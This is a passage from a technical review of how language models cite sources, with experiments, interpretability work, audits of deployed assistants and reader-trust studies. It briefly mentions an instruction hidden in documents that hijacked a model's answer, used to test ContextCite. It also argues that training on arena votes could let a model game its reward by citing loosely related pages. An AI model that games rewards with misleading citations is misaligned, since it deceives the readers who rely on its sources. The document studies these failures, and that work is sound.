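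Three search agents trained from the same Qwen model did no better than the original. Their developers had trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. One of the agents, R-Search, followed the planted words slightly more often than the original model on all four datasets. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same passages and turned off the agents' own searching. They estimate that they would have detected a change of about seven points, so the training may have had a smaller benefit.

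Planting experiments show that models choose citations partly by matching words, but they don't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have read Carl Weathers's name in a good passage and then added a bad citation. An experimenter has to change the fact in the passages to find out where the answer came from.

### Changing the fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this on six open models. A program finds a value, usually a date, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. It replaces that value with a false one throughout the passages and submits the question again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages. If it repeats the original, it answered from memory, because the original value is no longer in its input.

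The table shows results on ASQA, the dataset of ambiguous factual questions, with dates shifted by 18 to 40 years.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 | 93% |
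| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 | 98% |

Most answers followed the passages, which is more reassuring than the planting results. But the four larger models cited a passage for nearly all the claims they made from memory, so a citation is almost no help in telling whether a claim came from the passage or from the model's memory.

The rates depend heavily on the test. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 8.5% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and 17.6% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. About a quarter of this model's usable answers gave both dates and included an objection that the source looked wrong. The 13.3% in the table counts these answers as coming from the passages, and excluding them would raise it to 20%. An early version of the test left the passages' titles unchanged, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

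The test also creates a conflict between the passage and the model's memory, so it measures how often memory overrides a passage that contradicts it. Usually the two agree, and then both may contribute to the answer, so it isn't obvious that the answer should be attributed to only one of them.

Abbas and colleagues found that an entailment model couldn't tell which claims the models had made from memory. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, checking each claim against its cited passage scored 0.532, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. None of the 35 memory claims agreed with its cited passage on the disputed value, so a careful reader would have rejected them all, and the entailment model was missing changed dates. This doesn't fit the paper's explanation, which is that models pick citations that agree with what they have written. The broader point still holds for unaltered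 passages, because they support both kinds of claim and even a perfect support checker would accept both.

### Removing passages: ContextCite

Tests that change a fact work only when the answer contains a short value to swap, and on ELI5 just 132 of 800 answers contained one. Removal tests work for any statement. Like SelfCite's training reward, they measure how much less likely the model is to write that statement when parts of its input are missing.

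*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known removal test. It distinguishes sources that *support* a statement from sources that *cause* the model to write it, and looks only for causes. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, this method should find the misread passage, even though a search for support would find nothing.

1. *Delete.* A program splits the input documents into sources, usually sentences, and makes about 32 copies of the input. In each copy, it keeps or deletes every source at random with equal probability.
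2. *Measure.* For each copy, the program records the probability *p* that the model would write the same statement, and converts it to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Probabilities are confined between 0 and 1, while log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear formula better.
3. *Fit.* The program finds the linear formula that best predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. A penalty on the weights (a technique called LASSO) sets most of them to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sources.
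4. *Read off.* Each source's weight is its score.

Suppose a model has written that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932. Passage A gives the date, passage B describes crowds celebrating in Sydney that month, and passage C is about the opera house. Five runs give these invented, rounded values:

| Passages kept | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.88 | 2 |
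| A, C | 0.73 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.12 | −2 |
| A | 0.73 | 1 |
| none | 0.05 | −3 |

With *a*, *b* and *c* equal to 1 when a passage is present and 0 when it is missing, one formula fits all five rows:

log-odds = −3 + 4*a* + 1*b* + 0*c*

Passage A has a weight of 4, B has 1 and C has 0. The penalty would shrink these weights slightly. Deleting A from the full input lowers the log-odds from 2 to −2, and the probability from 0.88 to 0.12, so the statement depends mainly on A. The −3 is the log-odds of the statement with no passages. If the model had learned the date in training, the probability in the last row might be 0.85 instead of 0.05, and all three weights would be close to zero.

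Real cases fit less neatly, but 32 deletions can be enough even for long inputs. In one of the paper's examples, two of the 98 sentences account for most of the effect. On three datasets and two small models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite consistently matched or beat alternatives based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. Those comparisons measure how well each method predicts the effects of further deletions, which is what ContextCite is fitted to do. In a more independent check, the researchers hid an instruction in the documents that hijacked the model's answer, so the cause was known. ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

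Redundant passages are a problem for ContextCite, as they are for SelfCite's reward. Suppose passages A and B both give the opening date, and the log-odds are 2 with either or both of them and −3 with neither. An ordinary linear fit to the four combinations gives each passage a weight of 2.5. This is a sensible division of credit, but the fit predicts that removing one passage would lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.68, when it actually stays at 0.88. A user can detect a bad fit by leaving a few deletions out of the fitting and comparing the fit's predictions for them with the measured results.

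Statements that follow from earlier ones cause a different error. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence depends on the first, which stays in place during the test, so the test may not identify the passage giving his birth date as a source. Deleting a sentence can also change who "he" refers to in the next one. The procedure takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel and the same runs can be used for every statement in the response.

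Removal tests cannot yet reliably identify claims the model made from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested deleting one passage at a time, which scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on the same scale as before. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without the passages did better, averaging 0.79. They still consider this too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what the model had learned, which can differ from what it used.

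### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also intervene on the model's internal computations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) studies the computation that determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation. The researchers gave the model simple questions with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one of the same form, and told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. After "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", for instance, the model can open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop.

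Their method, *activation patching*, copies the internal values of one component from one run into the other and measures how far the model's preference moves. For a preference *d* for the bracket over the full stop:

score = (*d* patched − *d* irrelevant) / (*d* relevant − *d* irrelevant)

If *d* is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one, and 1 after patching, the score is 3/6, so that component restored half of the citing behaviour.

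No single component controls citation. The model processes text in a series of layers, each with *attention heads*, which carry information between words, and an *MLP*, which transforms the information held at each word. An early MLP strengthens the representation of "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries it to "Uganda" in the question. The question's text is identical in both runs, yet patching the activations at that one word from one run into the other is enough to restore or break the citation. Heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 then add to the effect. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed over 60% of the citing behaviour, but patching a single head typically restored only 10% to 30%. A few later components push the model towards writing the citation bracket.

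van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model cites largely because a name in the document matches a name in the question, through a process that may run alongside the one that produces the answer. The components that most influenced citation did not include the model's representation of the answer. Adjusting these components also supports the view that the two processes are separate. Amplifying them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with a negligible effect on the answers, and weakening a related set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

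A weakness of this design is that the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was a good sign of relevance. A document stating that Uganda exports coffee would be a better test, because it contains the right name but not the answer. The researchers also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap.

So far, the result has transferred only weakly to questions that need several documents. On 6,808 such questions from HotpotQA, the model cited exactly the right set of documents 0.1% of the time. Amplifying the same components by 20% raised this to 2.4%. Both figures are probably too low because of some near-misses in formatting. Van Dort and Heuss studied only this one model, so it is unknown whether larger models, or models trained specifically to cite, work the same way.

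### What each design can guarantee

Post-hoc attribution can't show where a draft came from. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, which is true of a method like CiteFix that changes only the citations, but not entirely true of systems that also edit the text. When RARR changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" because of a snippet, or LaMDA corrects Rafael Nadal's age from a search result, the new words come from the source and the rest of the sentence comes from the draft. A system could record its edits and show readers which words came from a source.

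Inline citations may or may not be faithful. The passages are in the model's input while it writes, so they can influence every word, but its training can too. The same is true of WebGPT and GopherCite, even though both quote their sources exactly.

Attribute-first generation makes a model more likely to rely on the cited text, but a model trained on text about the Tay Bridge could still write "1879" without using the span that contains the date. Changing the date in the span and regenerating the sentence would test whether the model used the span. SEMQA's format ties answers more closely to the source because the facts in them are copied quotations, though training could still influence which quotations the model picks.

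### Does it matter to the reader?

Someone who only wants to check a fact, such as a bridge's opening date, may reasonably not care how the model arrived at it, as long as the cited page confirms it. People often write a sentence from memory and look up a reference afterwards, and nobody considers that deceptive. Citing only the passages that influenced an answer could even make citations worse, because ContextCite can give a low score to a passage that fully supports a claim the model could produce from memory. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a system should omit the citation for such a claim or give "model memory" as its source. Omitting the citation would leave the reader without a passage to check, so it seems better to cite a supporting passage and add the label beside it.

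The researchers argue that faithfulness matters in fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex and readers can't easily judge whether a source supports an answer. These readers rely on the source's reputation, which is a good reason to trust the answer only if the model used the source to write it. A model that starts from a conclusion may also cherry-pick passages that agree with it. The researchers acknowledge that a user study is still needed to measure how misleading citations affect trust.

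For a fact that the reader checks, it is enough that the cited source supports it. Faithfulness matters more to whoever runs the system and expects its answers to follow the documents. Suppose a hospital's assistant cites a guideline whose maximum dose matches what the model learned in training, so the answer passes every support test. If the hospital then replaces the guideline with one that halves the dose, the model may keep giving the old figure with a link to the new document. The hospital could check for this beforehand by changing a few doses in test copies of the guideline and asking the same questions again.

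## Auditing the citations of deployed systems

Unlike the hospital, people outside the company that runs an assistant usually can't edit its documents and ask again. They see only the finished answer and its links, but they can check whether the links open and whether the pages support the claims.

### An audit step by step

The auditor collects questions like those users ask, saves the full answers, and downloads the cited pages straight away, because web pages change. Checking then takes six steps.

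1. *Pair claims with citations.* Split each answer into sentences or single facts and list the citations attached to each. Decide beforehand how much text a citation at the end of a paragraph covers.
2. *Open each link.* If the page doesn't load, find out whether it ever existed.
3. *Test the topic.* Check that the page deals with the subject of the claim.
4. *Test support.* Apply the AIS test to the claim and the page. Compare names, dates and numbers, what each number counts, and how strongly the source puts the point.
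5. *Record missing citations.* List the claims that need a source and have none.
6. *Judge the source.* Look at its date and publisher, and at whether the answer leaves out sources that disagree.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC collected real failures in their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). The table gives five of them.

| Failure | Question | What the assistant did |
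|---|---|---|
| Invented link | Is Türkiye in the EU? | ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", which does not exist |
| Relevant page without the claim | Should I worry about the bird flu? | ChatGPT named Shropshire and parts of Dorset as places where poultry had to stay indoors; the cited BBC article doesn't contain this, and it was false |
| Number with the wrong scope | Should I worry about the bird flu? | ChatGPT reported seven cases in "the UK and Europe"; seven was the figure for the UK alone |
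| Altered wording | What did Marine Le Pen do? | ChatGPT said her successor lacked "experience"; the source suggested that he lacked "preparation" |
| Outdated source | What does NATO do? | Copilot gave NATO 30 members, without Sweden, and cited a 2023 news story; Sweden joined in 2024, which made 32 |

Only the last step catches the NATO error, because the link works and the story matches the claim. At step 4, a careless auditor could wrongly accept the bird flu figure after just looking for a "seven" in a report on British cases and finding one.

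Step 2 can give different results for the same link. In *L-MARS* (2025), a study of a legal research system, a person rechecked a small sample of links that an automated judge had already tried. Five links opened for both, 15 only for the judge, and 10 only for the person. The two used different connections, and some pages may have changed between the checks. Before calling a link invented, an auditor should try it from another connection and search for the page's title.

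Auditors also disagree about step 5. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) requires a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and exempts little more than questions to the user and the assistant's statements about itself. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* also exempts introductions, transitions and summaries of claims that already have citations.

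A human audit of short answers is affordable. Liu and colleagues paid $1 for each cited answer, which took about four minutes. Long reports take much longer to check. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators each checked 20 research runs, and one pass took 25 to 50 hours. The runs averaged 286 claims and 155 actions such as searches. Most auditors therefore check a sample or use a model. If 70% of 200 randomly chosen citations support their claims, the margin of error is about six points at 95% confidence, and wider if many of the citations come from the same few reports.

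### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. They put 1,450 questions to each, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. The 34 annotators applied the AIS test. Pairs of annotators agreed at least 82% of the time on the 250 answers that three people judged.

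| System | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 |

Roughly half the sentences in the systems' answers were not fully supported by their citations, and a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. YouChat left most of its sentences without support, but annotators found its answers the most helpful.

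Helpfulness and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because it comes from only four averages, and the helpfulness scores span just 0.28 points. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the correlation. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which kept its citations accurate but sometimes made the answer useless. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

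Recall also varied by type of question, and was 63.4% for Google searches with a short factual answer and 44.3% for the exam essays. The researchers think recall depends on whether the search finds a page that answers the question, and for an essay question there may be no such page.

### Fourteen models in 2026

By 2026, auditors had whole reports to check. Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consultancy PwC, ran 14 models in a research agent of their own, so their results describe the models and not products such as ChatGPT's deep research. They drew 130 questions from two public benchmarks. A program extracted each citation with the sentences it covered and fetched the page, and three tests followed:

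- *Link works*: the page loads.
- *Relevant content*: a judge model decides whether the page deals with the topic of the claim.
- *Fact check*: a judge model decides whether the page supports the facts in the claim. A fact that the page contradicts, omits or leaves uncertain scores 0.

The paper calls the third result "factual accuracy", but the test measures support. In the table, "reports" is the share of questions for which the model produced any valid citations.

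| Model | Reports (%) | Link works (%) | Relevant (%) | Supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100.0 | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
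| Pixtral Large (open) | 16.7 | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 30.0 | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B (open) | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For each of the 11 closed models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39% to 77%. The three open models mostly failed to produce a cited report.

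Onweller and colleagues argue that models that cite more are less well supported by their citations. GPT-5 Mini fits this pattern, since it produced the most citations and had the lowest support of any closed model. The comparison between companies is less convincing, because GPT-5.2 did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and better than Claude Opus 4.6.

They tested the idea more directly by setting seven different caps on the number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, for two models. The table shows the share of supported claims.

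| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Support fell by an average of 42 percentage points (written as "42%" in the paper), with drops of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Relative to their starting scores, these are declines of 79% and 28%. The paper attributes the fall to information overload, because a model with more pages in its input has more chances to mix up which page contained what.

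### How far to trust these numbers

The rule for pairing claims with citations probably lowers the scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage. If a passage has four sentences and one citation at the end, and the cited page supports only the last sentence, the program records four claims, three of them unsupported, and the score is 25%. Under the ALCE definitions, citation precision would be 100% and recall 25%. Some of what the study counts as false citations may therefore be missing citations. If deeper searching leads a model to write longer passages per citation, this rule alone would make measured support fall with depth.

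The relevance judge received at most 5,000 characters of each page, about 800 words. The paper doesn't specify a limit for the support judge, but if the same limit applied, any claim supported only by the later part of a long page would fail. The judge is a language model, and the paper doesn't report how often its verdicts match people's.

Sample sizes are unclear as well. No whole number of questions out of 130 gives a success rate of 16.7% or 83.3%, but every rate in the table fits 30 questions, so each model may have answered only 30. The depth test has no reported sample sizes, and an agent with two tool calls can't cite many pages. GPT-5.4's starting score of 78.6% could come from as few as 14 citations, in which case its true rate could be anywhere between about 52% and 92%.

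Much of GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17% happened at the two ends of the range. Between 10 and 100 calls, it lost 9 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16. Both models still declined, but these smaller drops are more believable than the full fall.

Even if the method caused half of the recorded failures, between 12% and 31% of the claims from closed models would still lack support on the page they cite.

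### Other audits of research agents

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited ChatGPT, Perplexity, You.com, Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini using scripts that operated their public websites. For each answer, they built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. Comparing the grids shows which citations are wrong and when a source that the answer lists but doesn't cite would have been the right one.

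In deep research mode, citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the products, much like the PwC results. The judge was again a model. Its verdicts on 100 cases had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's, and about 15% of the links couldn't be read. The paper also reports that 97.5% of the statements from Perplexity's deep research mode were not supported by any listed source, which looks odd given a citation accuracy of at least 40%. Both figures can be right only if most of the unsupported statements had no citation.

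DeepTRACE also measures one-sidedness, which can't be detected by checking citations one at a time. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. GPT-5's deep research mode was one-sided on 54.7% of these questions, You.com's on 63.1%, and Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode on 94.8%.

To find out where the errors start, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, opened up three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each of these divides the work among several agents. Searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, and sorted the mistakes into four types:

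- *Hallucination*: the input doesn't fully support the sentence.
- *Uncited input reliance*: the input supports the sentence, but that part of the input had no citation.
- *Uncited output*: the agent dropped the citation.
- *Insufficient citations*: the agent kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. AI-Q's searcher also writes summaries that combine all the documents from a search, and its error rate on those was 62%. The rate for AI-Q's researcher, which runs on a small open model, was 71%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, where the information was in the input but could not be traced to its source.

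These results support the overload explanation better than the PwC depth test does, because they show errors appearing when a model merges documents. They also suggest repairs. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information, and giving it original snippets instead of the researcher's notes, raised citation recall by 5% and precision by 3 to 7 points. The evidence comes from 20 questions and a GPT-5 mini judge, whose labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

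### Journalists as judges

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) used only human judges. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in June and July 2025. The assistants answered the same 30 core news questions in 14 languages, and some broadcasters added their own.

The journalists found a significant issue, one that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common cause. EBU (2025) reports missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. According to the security association ASIS, 81% of answers had at least one issue, significant or minor.

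About a third of all answers had a significant sourcing issue, but that average describes none of the four assistants well because it depends heavily on Gemini. According to the EBU, Gemini had such an issue in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant was below 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%, and Gemini accounted for more than half of all the sourcing failures.

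These rates count answers, so they can't be compared with the rates per citation from other audits. The judges also had a stake in the results, since broadcasters want assistants to credit them properly and may be strict about it. But they were professionals reading the sources in their own languages, and no other audit here had such judges. The results improved over a short time. A BBC study from February 2025 found significant issues in 51% of answers. ASIS gives 37% for the later study, presumably for the BBC's part of it, as the overall figure was 45%.

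### Invented references in scholarly papers

Dead and invented links are now the rarest failure in systems that search, because the addresses come from the search results. Models that write references from memory invent them much more often. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. The fabricated references named real journals, and 18% of them had hyperlinks, compared with 5% of the real ones.

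*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports a study in *The Lancet* in which Topaz and colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The study counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier, such as a DOI, didn't match the details given and its title was missing from the major databases.

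That rule misses some fabricated references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue but entirely wrong authors, all prominent in the field. A title search would not have caught it. Automatic checks also flag many references that aren't fabricated. Of the study's 464 suspicious references, a conservative manual check confirmed only 30 as fabricated.

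Invented references also appear in papers by researchers who build language models. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from EMNLP 2025.

According to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), the increase comes mostly from papers in which a small fraction of the references are invented, and few papers are full of them. Rates of invented references were higher in papers whose style suggested AI assistance and in those with one author or a small team. Editors therefore can't rely on spotting obviously bad manuscripts and have to check every reference. A program can do most of the work of checking whether the references exist.

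### What readers do with citations

If authors and reviewers miss references that don't exist, ordinary readers are unlikely to notice when a cited page exists but doesn't contain the claim, since most never open it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

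Pew reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and recorded only the first three links in each summary, so the 1% is approximate. Searches that trigger summaries are also longer and more often phrased as questions, which may explain part of the difference between 8% and 15%. Someone reading a research report before a medical decision will presumably check more sources than someone who wants a quick fact.

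Citations affect readers who don't open them. In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask GPT-4 ten questions through a website (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Participants saw answers with zero, one or five citations, assigned at random. For some, the citations were the top Google results for the text of the answer, and for others they were links from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

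Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. The paper reports that this held even when the citations were random, although participants trusted those answers less than ones with relevant citations. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and checking meant only moving the mouse over the citation number to see the address. When they checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. That difference isn't significant, but with so few checked answers the test could have missed a real one.

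People who checked the citations also trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues take this to suggest that distrust leads people to check, but seeing an irrelevant address could also have lowered their trust. No one verified that the "relevant" links supported the answers.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger sample. Visitors to the researchers' website asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and could vote for the better one. The site collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,600 votes between March and May 2025. The researchers estimated how each feature of an answer related to winning. They found that answers with more citations tended to get more votes, as did longer answers, and that the association was stronger for length.

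For about 800 conversations, a language model opened the cited pages and labelled each claim's citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Under the researchers' formula, an answer one standardised unit ahead in supporting citations would win about 57.2% of the time (coefficient 0.29), and one that far ahead in irrelevant citations would win about 56.7% of the time (coefficient 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

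This is a correlation, and length may explain part of it, because longer answers have room for more citations of every kind. The "irrelevant" group also includes near misses, such as loosely related pages and claims that differ slightly from the source, which a voter could easily mistake for support. This makes the result easier to explain but no less worrying, because near misses are the most common failure in the audits.

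Answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media tended to get slightly more votes, while those that cited Wikipedia tended to get slightly fewer. Miroyan and colleagues examined losing answers that cited Wikipedia and concluded that they probably lost because its articles were often too broad for the question, or too static for a question about current events.

### Consequences for training on preferences

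Miroyan and colleagues fitted the votes with the same kind of formula that turns WebGPT's reward into a probability. A reward model trained on these votes would therefore probably learn to credit irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. A model trained by reinforcement learning could then easily raise its reward by citing loosely related pages, which are nearly always at hand, instead of supporting pages, which take searching and careful reading to find. WebGPT's developers had warned about references chosen to convince labellers, but those references at least had to appear to support the answer.

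The arena result suggests that ordinary users' votes are a poor source of training data for citations unless somebody separately checks whether the sources support the answer. It doesn't show that all training on preferences rewards bad citations, because arena voters have to open the links, while WebGPT's labellers had the extracts beside the answer.

A developer could do this by removing answers that fail a support test before people compare the rest, or by scoring support as a separate reward, as GopherCite and DR Tulu do in different ways. Showing voters the exact passage would also help, since short highlighted citations roughly halved checking time in the attribute-first experiments.

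Usage data won't replace an audit, because a product could have very bad citations for a long time without its clicks or ratings showing it. If readers follow a citation on 1% of visits, and 30% of the pages they reach don't support the claim, they could notice a bad citation on only three visits in a thousand.

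## Choosing between the approaches

The five designs differ most in when they introduce evidence and how they treat claims that no source supports. The table shows each design in its basic form.

| Design | When evidence enters | What developers train | What a citation points to | Unsupported claims | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Before writing, as quotations collected while browsing | A browsing and writing model, and a reward model | A stored extract from a web page | Stay, unless the reward model prefers another attempt | Relies on convenient or unreliable sources |
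| LaMDA | After a draft | One model, on dialogues that people corrected | A web page, for the whole message or for particular words | Often disappear or give way to another claim | Changes the subject, or leaves unclear what the link covers |
| RARR | After the text is finished | Nothing new; it prompts an existing model | Up to five snippets for the whole passage | Stay, unless the evidence contradicts them | Changes a correct claim to fit irrelevant evidence |
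| Inline citation | In the input, during writing | Nothing, or the writing model | A numbered passage, sometimes a sentence | Stay, often with the closest passage cited | Cites a page on the right topic that lacks the claim |
| Attribute-first generation | Before writing, as selected spans | Nothing, or a model for each step | The exact spans assigned to the sentence | Can slip in from text next to a span | Omits what the selection missed, or cites too little context |

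WebGPT and attribute-first generation both collect exact quotations before writing, but only attribute-first generation assigns them to particular sentences in advance.

### One question, five procedures

This example uses an invented bridge and shows the output expected from each procedure, not test results.

> Document A: The Arden Bridge opened on 4 May 1931.
>
> Document B: Ruth Callan designed the Arden Bridge. In 1927 the council awarded the building contract for £1.6 million.
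>
> Question: Who designed the Arden Bridge, when did it open, and what did it finally cost?

Neither document gives the final cost, and the contract price is easy to mistake for it. Suppose the language model also learned from a poor source during training that the bridge opened in 1930 and cost £2 million.

- *WebGPT* finds both documents and quotes the designer, the opening date and the contract price. Some of its 64 attempts would probably admit that they found no final cost, and others would give £1.6 million. The reward model then chooses, and it may well prefer an answer to all three parts of the question to one with a gap.
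- *LaMDA* drafts a reply from memory: "Ruth Callan designed it. It opened in 1930 and cost £2 million." A query about the opening returns Document A, and the model corrects the date. A query about the cost returns the contract price. The model may present this as the final cost, or drop the cost without telling the user that the search failed.
- *RARR* receives the same draft as finished text. It changes 1930 to 4 May 1931 and leaves the designer alone. If it decides that the contract price contradicts "£2 million", it inserts the wrong figure. If it decides that the snippet is irrelevant, it keeps the unsupported one. The attribution report could include the contract sentence in both cases, which would look like support.
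- *Inline citation* can give the best answer: "Ruth Callan designed the Arden Bridge (B). It opened on 4 May 1931 (A). The documents do not give its final cost." The likeliest error is "It cost £1.6 million (B)", especially if the prompt doesn't tell the model to admit gaps.
- *Attribute-first generation* selects three spans and writes: "Ruth Callan designed the Arden Bridge, which opened on 4 May 1931. The council awarded the building contract for £1.6 million." Both sentences have full support, but the answer never mentions that the final cost is missing. A sentence admitting this would have no span to cite. If the selected span were only "£1.6 million", the writing step could also turn it into the final cost.

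An AIS check would catch the contract price presented as the final cost, but not the unreported omission, because every sentence in that answer has support. A developer who cares about completeness needs a separate check that lists the facts the question asks for and confirms that the answer gives each one or reports it missing.

Letting a system decline to answer doesn't solve this. GopherCite accepts or declines a question as a whole, so if it declined here, it would also withhold the designer and the date. *CAGE* declines only when its map of the evidence contains no supported points, so it would probably answer two parts of the question and omit the third.

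### What an answer costs

The table gives a rough count of calls to the main language model, based on the settings in the original papers. The count is for a three-sentence answer, assuming RARR generates six questions and finds two disagreements.

| Design | Calls counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, best-of-64 | 64 attempts, each with up to 100 actions and one answer | Up to 6,464 |
| WebGPT, one attempt | Up to 100 actions and one answer | Up to 101 |
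| LaMDA | One draft, up to four queries, one reply | Up to 6 |
| RARR | Three sets of questions, six agreement tests, two edits | 11 |
| Inline citation | One answer | 1 |
| Attribute-first, separate calls | One selection, one plan, three sentences | 5 |
| Attribute-first, merged version | One selection, one plan with the text | 2 |

The WebGPT totals are upper limits, because the model can stop browsing early, and they exclude the reward model's 64 scores. LaMDA's draft counts as one call, although the model writes several candidates. RARR's total excludes writing the original text, which another system may have done. Its six searches fetch up to 30 web pages.

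Calls also differ in size. A browsing command is a few words long, while a selection step has to process every document. The table also leaves out the resources used for training, which were substantial for WebGPT.

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, measured the cost of inline citation and attribute-first generation with a recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on summaries of several news articles. He compared both with his own system, CAMS, which works in five steps:

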